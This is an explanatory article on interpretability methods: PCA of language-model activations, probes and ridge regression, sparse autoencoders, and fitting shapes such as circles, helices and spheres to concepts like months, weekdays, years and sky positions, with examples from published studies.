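# Mapping principal-component subspaces of language model activations to geometric models

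## Activations, principal components and probes

In interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, researchers often compare a language model's internal computations with a geometric shape. They record the lists of numbers the model computes while processing certain words and keep the few directions along which those lists differ most. They then fit a regression from this small space to a known shape, such as a circle for the months or a map for cities. If the fit is good, a word's position in the small space gives a date or a place.

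*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the months of the year. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on the phrase "The month of the year is" followed by each month name. For each month, they recorded the model's 2,304 activation values at the end of the phrase, giving twelve points in a 2,304-dimensional space. Along the two directions in which the points vary most, they form a ring in calendar order, with December beside January. When the model receives only the month names, "May" sits off the ring because the word is also a verb. With the phrase in front, this distortion fades from layer to layer. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported calendar circles, including the same arrangement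 of months at layer 5 of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

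The layers do not overwrite the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a "residual stream" for each token, from which every layer reads its input and to which it adds its result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

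where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. At any depth, then, the vector is the original token embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer a final matrix turns it into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the value of this running vector at one layer for one token. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the activation at "May" depends on the words before it, and this is how the lead-in phrase can repair the ring.

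An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. A single coordinate usually means little on its own because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and the matrices that read from it and write to it in the same way would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So researchers look for directions and subspaces. A direction is a vector of length one, and a point's coordinate along it is the dot product of the two. A subspace is the flat region that a few directions span, such as a plane inside the 2,304 dimensions. Layers can keep different information in different subspaces, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a small part of the space holds the month and little else.

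### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to choose a low-dimensional subspace of the activation space. It takes $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and needs no labels.

The first step is to centre the data. The researcher computes the mean activation $\mu$ and subtracts it from every point, which removes whatever all the months have in common, including the effect of the shared prompt. The second step is the covariance matrix,

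$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top,$$

a $d \times d$ table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The third step finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions $v_j$ that satisfy $S v_j = \lambda_j v_j$, and sorts them by their eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ from largest to smallest. These are the principal components. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. *Principal Component Analysis* (2016) describes the result as a new set of perpendicular axes for the same data.

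Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, so $\lambda_j / \sum_k \lambda_k$ is that component's share of the total variance. A point's score on a component is its coordinate along that component, $z_{ij} = v_j \cdot (x_i - \mu)$. Keeping two scores per month replaces 2,304 numbers with two, which are the coordinates used to plot the ring.

If twelve points lay evenly spaced on a circle, the first two components would each have half of the variance and the rest would have none. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) gives leading eigenvalues of 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76 for month vectors built from word counts in 17 million words of Wikipedia. These vectors are much simpler than a language model's activations. The first two components form the ring but have only about 2.3 times the variance of the next two, so a good deal of the months' arrangement lies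 outside the plane of the plot.

### Linear and ridge regression

PCA uses only the activations, not real-world quantities such as dates. To connect activations with such a quantity, a researcher trains a probe, a simple model that predicts the quantity from the activation. Most probes are linear regressions. The activations form the rows of a matrix $A$, and the targets form a matrix $Y$, which has one column if the target is a year and two if it is latitude and longitude. With both matrices centred, the prediction is $\hat{Y} = AW$, and ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients $W$ that minimise the sum of squared errors.

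Activations have so many dimensions that this can go badly wrong. Twelve months and 2,304 coefficients allow a perfect fit to almost any set of targets, including random ones. Ridge regression, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970, limits the damage by adding a penalty on large coefficients. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to recover a map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models. With the penalty written as $\alpha$, their formula is

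$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \alpha\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. As $\alpha$ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero, by different amounts along different principal components. If $s_j$ is the sum of squared scores on component $j$, ridge keeps a fraction $s_j/(s_j+\alpha)$ of the least-squares coefficient along that component. With $\alpha = 1$, a component with $s_j = 9$ keeps 90% and one with $s_j = 1/9$ keeps 10%. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) states that smaller principal components are shrunk more. Ordinary regression on only the largest few principal components has a similar but more abrupt effect, since it leaves the coefficients along those components unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

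The usual measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average target. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. Correlation is more lenient. Suppose the true years are 1900, 1940 and 1980 and a probe predicts 1930, 1940 and 1950. The predictions lie on a straight line against the truth, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1. The rank (Spearman) correlation, which looks only at order, is also 1. Yet $R^2$ is about 0.44, because the probe has squeezed eighty years into twenty. A probe with a high rank correlation and a modest $R^2$ has found the order of events without their dates.

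All of these numbers are meaningful only when computed on held-out data, examples that were not used in the fit. Karkada and colleagues demonstrated this with word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) for years in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. In each of 100 trials, they trained an unpenalised linear probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others, while varying how many principal components the probe could use. When the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, the training error fell to zero and the test error jumped to a peak. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the peak. Gurnee and Tegmark chose their penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others and selects the $\alpha$ with the lowest error.

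### The linear representation hypothesis

The use of linear tools rests on a conjecture about how models store information, called the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims. The first is that each feature, meaning each property of the text that the model represents, lies along a single direction. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of such features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) combines them as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $z(x)$ lists the strength of every feature in the input $x$, with all but a few entries at zero. For example, the activation at "March" in a French news report might be the sum of a direction for months, one for French and one for politics, while thousands of other directions contribute nothing.

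A ring of months does not fit the first claim. If month $m$ sits at $30m$ degrees on a unit circle, February and October have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.5, and February and April have the same vertical coordinate, so neither axis alone distinguishes all twelve months. It is also unnatural to call the axes two separate features. By the criterion of Engels and colleagues, a feature is truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The squares of the ring's two coordinates always sum to 1, so knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

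The second claim survives, since a sum can include a term from a plane as easily as a term from a line. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the wider version as

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x).$$

Here $F(x)$ is the set of features present in the input, $\rho_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$, and $v_f(x)$ is a unit vector in that feature's subspace. If $v_f$ is constant, this is the original hypothesis. For the months, $v_f$ changes direction with the month. The ring is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace, and linear regression can find it.

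How much this counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are, and they question whether the weak version is specific enough to be called a hypothesis. Circular months count against only the strong version, and even that is open to dispute. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered month circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional, so a ring on a plot is weak evidence about what the underlying features are.

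### Interventions and the steps of the procedure

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own probes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a subspace from the activations, often by setting it to its average over many prompts, to see what the model can no longer do. Patching replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from another run. Steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction to change the model's output.

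The whole procedure, from prompts to interventions, runs as follows.

1. Collect activations: choose the words, the prompts, the layer and the token, and run the model. Many researchers then average over prompts to get one class mean per word.
2. Choose a subspace, usually the span of the top few principal components. Engels and colleagues kept five for their calendar tasks.
3. State a shape, as a formula that gives every value of the real-world quantity a point. For month $m$ on a circle the point is $(\cos(2\pi m/12), \sin(2\pi m/12))$.
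4. Fit the regression that links the scores to those points.
5. Test the fit on held-out examples and against rival shapes.
6. Read off coordinates, such as a position along a line or an angle and radius on a circle.
7. Intervene on the subspace and measure the change in the model's output.

Few studies follow the list exactly. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their main probes to full activations and later used principal components to check that the probes had not simply memorised places. The last step can also change how the results of all the others are interpreted, as it did for the days of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day in Llama 3.1 8B, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven means, and steered the model around it in equal steps from an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly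 in between, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states rather than if every point on the curve stood for a moment in the week.

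## What principal components keep and lose

Choosing a subspace, the second step of that procedure, depends heavily on which activations go into the PCA. Suppose a set of activations has mean $\mu$ and the columns of the matrix $U_k$ are its first $k$ principal components. The principal-component subspace is the flat region through $\mu$ that these $k$ directions span, and the projection of an activation $x$ onto it is

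$$\hat{x} = \mu + U_k U_k^\top (x - \mu).$$

No other flat region of $k$ dimensions has a smaller sum of squared distances to the data, and none keeps more of the variance. But $\mu$ and $U_k$ depend on which activations are chosen, so the same layer has different principal components for running text, the twelve month names and emotions.

### Single tokens, averages and differences

The simplest input is the activation at every token in a body of text, but with nothing left out, the top components often have little to do with any concept. Many models produce "massive activations", enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer across ten models. Leaving out the first token cut that share from 97%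 to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, so dropping the first token does not always help. With a PC1 like this, a plot of two components can show nearly all of the variance and contain nothing about months or places.

Class means avoid much of this. Averaging over many prompts cancels what is peculiar to each prompt, and every class gets equal weight however common the word is. The variation between prompts is large for the days of the week. In web excerpts that end in a weekday, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter was a shift that the preceding text applied to all seven days alike. When they ended every excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted that excerpt's mean over the seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii.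 Averages need matched prompts too, because if Monday's mean comes from office emails and Saturday's from sports reports, the difference between the two kinds of text remains in the means and looks like a difference between days.

When PCA is run on class means, the percentage of variance explained also applies only to those means. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran PCA on several hundred vectors, one for each role a model could play, and needed between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of their variance. On 18,777 responses to real chat prompts, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in the activations.

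Studies of emotion often use difference vectors, such as the mean activation for angry text minus the mean for neutral text. This changes the direction assigned to each emotion, but it may not change the principal components at all. If $m_e$ is the mean for emotion $e$, $\bar{m}$ the average of these means and $b$ a shared baseline, then centring gives

$$(m_e - b) - (\bar{m} - b) = m_e - \bar{m},$$

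and the baseline drops out. It has an effect on the PCA only if the researcher skips the centring, rescales the difference vectors first or gives each class its own baseline.

Another option is to remove a whole subspace of neutral variation. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal settings, ran PCA on activations from 250 neutral stories and took the components that together explained half the variance. It projected these components out of every emotion direction. On held-out stories, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. This doesn't show how much the removal helped, because the comparison is with chance and not with the original directions. The projection also deletes any part of an emotion direction that lies along the neutral components.

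### Rebuilding activations from sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, with its strength, is called a feature. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations using only the features in one group, and ran PCA on the result. This removes most of the unrelated content of a sentence, but it also adds the SAE's errors and omits any token on which no feature in the group is active.

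In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older open models, this method produced circles of days and months, usually in PCs 2 and 3. The circle widened along PC1, an "intensity" direction, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. A plot of PCs 1 and 2 would have shown the cone from the side.

The method assumes that the features for one concept form a compact group. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this for concepts that lie on a curve or surface. In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed set of features spans the concept's subspace, and all of them are active at every point. At the other extreme, called shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and few are active together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many overlapping features together represent the shape, and no small group represents all of it.

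They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features per input, and did worse with fewer or more. They then tested five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as temperature, age, colour and years. For each concept, they added features one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more features than the concept's subspace has dimensions, which indicates dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on years with the same final digit, while others represented the decade. Features for days of the week tended to respond to a single day.

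A single SAE feature often captures only a local piece of a curved concept, and even a group of features can distort the whole. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of plotting days and colours from the three most relevant features for each. Projecting the original activations onto the span of those features and then running PCA worked best, recovering the continuous shape more faithfully than PCA on rebuilt activations, which Engels and colleagues used. Grouping features by similar direction worked poorly, because features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Statistics on which features are active together separated the concepts better, although this test covered only three concepts with three features each.

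### Variance is not relevance

The top principal components capture whatever varies most, which may not be the concept of interest. Gupta and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock hours and all seven days. PC1 explained 19.5% of the variance, and 99% of the variation along it was between hours. The days formed a ring in PCs 2 and 3, which explained 13.5% and 11.5%. Keeping only the first two components would have flattened the ring into a line.

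A signal can also account for too little of the variance to appear in an ordinary plot. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on two datasets in turn, and a linear probe on the activations could then tell the datasets apart. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two components, which held less than 7% and 6% of the variance. The first ten components together held less than 30%.

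*Representation biases* (2025) suggests one reason useful information can have low variance. In networks trained to use both an easy and a hard feature of their input, most units responded to the easy one. Even in units that carried the hard feature, the easy one usually explained more of the activity. PCA would rank the easy feature higher, although the networks had learned both.

Variance is the least reliable guide to what the model uses when the model runs on the top components alone. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) replaced the activations between blocks 3 and 8 of GPT-2 with their projections onto the top components and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

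| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it. PCA measures only the variance. Massive activations probably also contribute to the figures, since Delisle and Tan report that PC1 alone holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers. Perplexity measures prediction across text in general, so keeping only eight components could ruin it and still preserve all the information about one narrow concept. The result is therefore a reason not to discard the small components, but it is only weak evidence about a particular ring or map.

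### Rank, sign and rotation

When the input is a set of class means, the number of classes limits the number of components. After centring, the $n$ means sum to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and together the means span at most $n-1$ dimensions. The means for the seven days of the week span at most six dimensions, and those for the twelve months at most eleven, even in a model with thousands of dimensions.

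With only a few points, the first components hold a large share of the variance even when the points have no meaningful arrangement. Seven equidistant points, which have no order, have one sixth of their variance on each of six components. The top two components of seven means therefore always hold at least a third of the variance, and for random points they usually hold more. A plot of seven weekday means that shows 40% of the variance is much less impressive than a plot of 10,000 separate tokens that shows the same percentage.

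The limit also applies to a curve through the means, because the usual smooth curve, a cubic spline, stays inside the span of the points it joins. In the clock-time experiment, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Taking seven day means would have averaged this variation away before the PCA.

The sign of each principal component is arbitrary because if $v$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so is $-v$, with the same eigenvalue. The software returns one or the other. If the months form a ring, flipping one axis reverses their order from clockwise to anticlockwise, so two research teams can get equally valid mirror-image plots from the same activations.

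Equal variances cause a further ambiguity. Take $n$ points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, at angles $\theta_i$, with $n$ at least 3. Their variance along an axis at angle $\phi$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos^2(\theta_i - \phi) = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every $\phi$. No axis in the plane has more variance than another, so any perpendicular pair can serve as the two components. Real rings are slightly uneven, and small irregularities then decide the axes. With shares as close as the 13.5% and 11.5% in the clock-time experiment, a different set of prompts could turn the axes noticeably while the ring stayed in the same plane. It would be a mistake to call one of them the "weekend axis" because Saturday and Sunday happen to lie at its end.

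The distance between two days and the size of the angle between them do not depend on the choice of axes within the plane. The predictions of a linear regression on both scores do not depend on it either, with or without a ridge penalty, because the coefficients rotate along with the axes. The plane itself is stable as long as the variances of its two components are well above the variance of the third. If the third component's variance is nearly as large as the second's, the third component can mix into the plane too.

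### Analysing components one at a time

Rotation does matter when researchers interpret each component separately. Lee and Vijayan (2026) did this in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, using prompts that teach a task by example, such as five countries with their capitals followed by a sixth country. Other tasks included antonyms, English-to-French translation and matching athletes to sports. They scaled the activations of all tokens to unit length, which limits the influence of massive activations, and kept 30 principal components. These held between 40% and 90% of the variance, depending on the model.

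For each layer and each component $i$, they fitted

$$a_i = \alpha q_i + \beta s_i + \gamma,$$

where $q_i$, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the coordinates of the query ("France"), the separator token and the answer ("Paris"). The fit used 1,000 examples from 200 prompts. Only a few components gave a high $R^2$, and they were not simply the ones with the most variance: in GPT-NeoX-20B, component 9 stood out across layers on the antonym task. The average of the three best values ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 over six models and six tasks. Shuffling the answers brought it down to 0.02 or less.

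The shuffle shows that a query and its answer are related along these components, but not necessarily by meaning. A component that tracked a token's position in the prompt would also make the query, separator and answer of one example rise together. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced each answer with a neutral token, such as a line break, from the same prompt. The $R^2$ again fell close to zero, but a component that tracked position could also produce this drop if the neutral token came from elsewhere in the prompt. Rotating two components with similar variance would also redistribute the $R^2$ values between them.

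The intervention is better evidence that the chosen components matter. Lee and Vijayan doubled the last separator's coordinates on the three components with the highest $R^2$, in five middle layers, and compared this with equally large changes along the three with the lowest. In three models, the first change altered the answer in 96% to 100% of trials and the second in 1% to 25%. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the first change altered about 70% of answers on two tasks but only 9% on the third. Disturbing a direction used in the task will change the answer however the model uses it, so the experiment supports a link between the components and the task but doesn't establish that the model solves the task by adding vectors.

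### Methods that use labels

If a concept has low variance, a researcher can use its labels to find a subspace for it. The main methods differ in what they optimise. In the table, $v$ is a candidate direction, $X$ the centred activations and $y$ the target. $S$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, $B$ is the covariance matrix of the class means, and $W$ is the within-class covariance matrix.

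| Method | What it optimises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance, $v^\top S v$ | A concept with little variance |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Separation of classes, $v^\top B v \,/\, v^\top W v$ | The order of the classes |
| Partial least squares (PLS) | Shared variation with the target, $\operatorname{cov}(Xv, y)^2$ | Curved relations, unless the target is transformed |
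| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | The model's output after a swap inside the subspace | Information the model holds but does not use for the task |

In the clock-time experiment, LDA with the seven days as classes would count the hours as variation within a class and suppress them, so its leading directions would separate the days. But LDA treats Monday and Tuesday as no more closely related than Monday and Friday. PLS maximizes the squared covariance between the scores and the target, which is the product of their variances and their squared correlation, so it is a compromise between PCA and regression. With the day of the year as a plain number, PLS looks for a line with 31 December and 1 January at opposite ends, but it can find a circle if the targets are the sine and cosine of the date.

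*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared PCA, LDA and PLS on activations for birthdays such as "the 10th of March". PCA failed where the dates did not line up with the directions of greatest variance, LDA gave interpretable clusters without an order, and PLS was limited to linear structure. The paper's own method fits a projection in which the distances between points match those of a shape the researcher chooses.

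DAS uses the model's behaviour to find a subspace. For example, it patches a candidate subspace from a prompt about Thursday into a prompt about Monday, and adjusts the subspace until the model answers the Monday prompt as if the prompt had said Thursday. This requires a task whose correct answer depends on the concept.

Like an unpenalised probe, all three supervised methods can fit noise, so they also need held-out data. A calendar ring in the top principal components is stronger evidence than one found by PLS, because PCA doesn't use the calendar labels. This advantage shrinks if the researcher looks through many pairs of components and reports the roundest. Engels and colleagues, for example, plotted the components that showed circular structure most clearly.

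### Choosing the number of components

Many studies choose $k$ by a variance threshold. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counted the components needed for 98% of the variance, while Bhalla and colleagues kept enough for 90% in their steering experiments. The same threshold can give very different subspaces. For example, with all tokens as input, a single component explains 90% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B. Other researchers fix $k$ in advance. Engels and colleagues chose five components to avoid overfitting their circular probe, a pair of regressions that predict the sine and cosine of an angle. A third approach is to choose the $k$ with the lowest error on held-out examples, so the choice depends on the concept.

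A sweep over $k$ repeats the fit with one component, then two, and so on. If a ring lies in PCs 2 and 3, the held-out score is poor at $k=1$, rises at 2 and 3, and then levels off. A slow climb suggests that many components each hold a little of the concept. For example, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that the correlation with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) was 0.89 for PC1 of its emotion vectors and 0.97 for several components together. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar sweep for places and years.

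Plots of later components can show structure that a single score does not. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, each token combined several separate factors, and successive pairs of components, from PCs 1 and 2 to PCs 11 and 12, sorted the tokens by different factors. A plot of only PCs 1 and 2 would have left out most of this structure.

With $n$ class means, a sweep over the number of components $k$ ends naturally at $k = n-1$, which is six for the weekdays. The components then reproduce every mean exactly, and an unpenalised regression can usually fit any targets, as it did for the training years in the experiment by Karkada and colleagues.

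## Lines, circles, helices and maps as geometric models

After choosing a subspace and a number of components, a researcher has to specify the shape that the points should form. A geometric model does this with a latent coordinate, which is the real-world quantity of interest, and a formula that gives every value of that quantity a point in space. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the formula as

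$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where $z$ is the latent coordinate, each $f_k$ is a function of it and each $u_k$ is a fixed direction in activation space. For a circle of months, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the cosine and sine of the month's angle, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ span the plane of the ring. The functions determine the shape, and the directions determine where it lies among the model's activations.

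### The candidate shapes

In the table, $\delta$ is the difference between two values of the latent coordinate, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1 for the half circle and the circle. The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Tiblias and colleagues use the same distances for the line, logarithmic line, half circle, circle and clusters.

| Shape | Point | Straight-line distance between two points |
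|---|---|---|
| Line | $t$ | $\lvert\delta\rvert$ |
| Logarithmic line | $\log t$ | $\lvert\log t - \log t'\rvert$ |
| Arc (half circle) | $(\cos \pi t,\ \sin \pi t)$ | $2\sin(\pi\lvert\delta\rvert/2)$ |
| Circle | $(\cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t)$ | $2\sin(\pi\lvert\delta\rvert)$ |
| Helix with period $T$ | $(\cos(2\pi t/T),\ \sin(2\pi t/T),\ ct)$ | $\sqrt{4\sin^2(\pi\delta/T) + c^2\delta^2}$ |
| Flat map | $(x, y)$ | $\sqrt{(x-x')^2+(y-y')^2}$ |
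| Sphere, latitude $a$, longitude $b$ | $(\cos a\cos b,\ \cos a\sin b,\ \sin a)$ | $2\sin(\psi/2)$, with $\psi$ the angle at the centre |
| Equidistant clusters | $e_i/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 within a category, 1 between categories |

On a logarithmic line, equal ratios take up equal lengths, so one day and ten days are as far apart as ten days and a hundred days. Tiblias and colleagues found that durations between one day and four years fit this shape best. But they had spaced the durations logarithmically, and they acknowledge that this may have produced the effect.

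A helix combines a circle with a line, so values one period apart sit directly above one another. With a period of $T = 10$, numbers that share a last digit line up. A helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis, so a plot of the wrong two components can hide the rise. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found a helix in GPT-2's position vectors, which encode each token's place in the text.

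The shape depends on the task as well as the latent coordinate. Tiblias and colleagues gave open models sentences about three people and three dates, followed by an unfinished sentence, and examined the activations at its last token. The dates fitted a circle best when the models had to name the person who acted first, but fitted clusters when they had to name the person born in spring. A line is enough to order dates within one year, so the circle seems to come from the calendar rather than the question.

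### Topology, distance and bending

Shapes can differ in topology, in distance along the curve and in bending. Topology is how the points connect, for instance whether December joins January. Distance along the curve is the length of each stretch, and bending is how the curve turns in the surrounding space.

Suppose the days of a year lie either on a straight line of length $\pi$ or on a half circle of radius 1. Both curves are open, and the distance along each from 1 January to 31 December is $\pi$. They differ only in how they bend, so the straight-line distance between the two ends is $\pi$ for the line and 2 for the half circle. A logarithmic line is also open and straight, but distances along it differ from those along an ordinary line. Extending the half circle to a full circle changes the topology, because December then connects to January.

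Straight-line distances between points on a loop cannot all equal the distances along it. If they did for the months of the year, April would be the midpoint between January and July, because it is three months from each and they are six months apart. October would be at the same point for the same reason, but April and October are six months apart. A researcher who fits a ring therefore has to state which kind of distance the model should match.

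Topology is hard to judge from a plot of only two principal components. Engels and colleagues describe GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century as a circle, while Tiblias and colleagues describe the shape as a U. Modell and colleagues plotted three components and saw an open curve that winds through space, as expected for a timeline.

A flat map of the night sky has the same problem, because it needs a cut somewhere, and neighbouring stars on either side of the cut end up at opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for such a cut in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 stars, constellations and other objects in prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", and fitted a regression from the top eight principal components to positions on a sphere. At their best, six of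 the models reached an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.85 on objects left out of the fit, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, roughly the radius of a constellation. They then measured how much each coordinate of the sphere and of the flat map contributed to the distances between activations. The map coordinate with the cut contributed nothing, which favours the sphere. With prompts about an object's age or discovery, however, the top eight components contained almost no information about its position in the sky.

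Many of these shapes bend through more dimensions than their topology requires. An open curve needs only one dimension and a loop only two, but Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B also vary along a third component. In the sky representation, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* found finer wave patterns over the sphere in addition to its three basic coordinates.

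Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because later layers read activations largely through linear operations. If years lay on a straight line, a linear readout could only rise or fall steadily from 1900 to 1999, so it could not be high for the 1950s and low before and after. A curve that bends through several dimensions makes more questions about the year easy to answer, because each further dimension adds a function that a linear readout can use.

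Later work by Modell supports this. He fitted the functions $f_k$ to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Besides the year itself, he found functions that, after a rotation, roughly separated the decades, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works. When he applied the same method to places in the United States, he found functions that identified individual states.

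Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* that the bending may also arise because each concept has to stay comparable with many others. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared 18 words for states of water with temperatures in Celsius. The pattern of differences among the water words correlated with the pattern among the corresponding temperatures, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for shuffled pairings. Within the Celsius scale, steps from colder to warmer had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24, whereas on a straight line it would be 1. Separate clusters or noise would also give a low value, so this is better evidence against a line than for a smooth curve. The correlation between the two domains also does not establish that the need to keep them comparable caused the bending.

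### Rings from grouped autoencoder features

Engels and colleagues found their rings without first fitting a shape. They reasoned that an SAE would represent a ring with many features spread around it, only a few of them active at a time, because training penalises every active feature. Two features could span the plane, but both would be active at nearly every point, which would incur a larger penalty. Neighbouring features on the ring have similar directions, so a chain of neighbours can link even opposite sides. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, grouping the features by direction recovered both circles.

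In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Besides the weekday and month rings, they found an ordered ring for years of the twentieth century. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours and dropped every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 groups, of which they inspected some 2,000. On the month ring, tokens for "winter" fell between December and January, and on the weekday ring, tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday. These positions make sense if the angle represents time, but would be a coincidence if the rings only arranged the twelve month names and seven weekday names.

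They found no other clear shapes in Mistral. Either such shapes are rare or the method misses most of them. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues later measured makes the second explanation plausible.

### When is a ring a single feature?

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible, meaning truly multi-dimensional, if it is neither separable nor a mixture. A feature is separable if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into independent parts $a$ and $b$. It is a mixture if, after such a split, some but not all of the data has $b = 0$.

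Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close they come. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b),$$

the smallest mutual information over all rotations. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one part reveals about the other. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated it from a 40-by-40 grid. The mixture index is

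$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(\lvert v \cdot f + c\rvert < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right),$$

which in two dimensions is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin band around some line. The band extends on each side by $\epsilon$ times the typical distance of the points from the line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Despite its name, the separability index is low when a feature is easy to separate.

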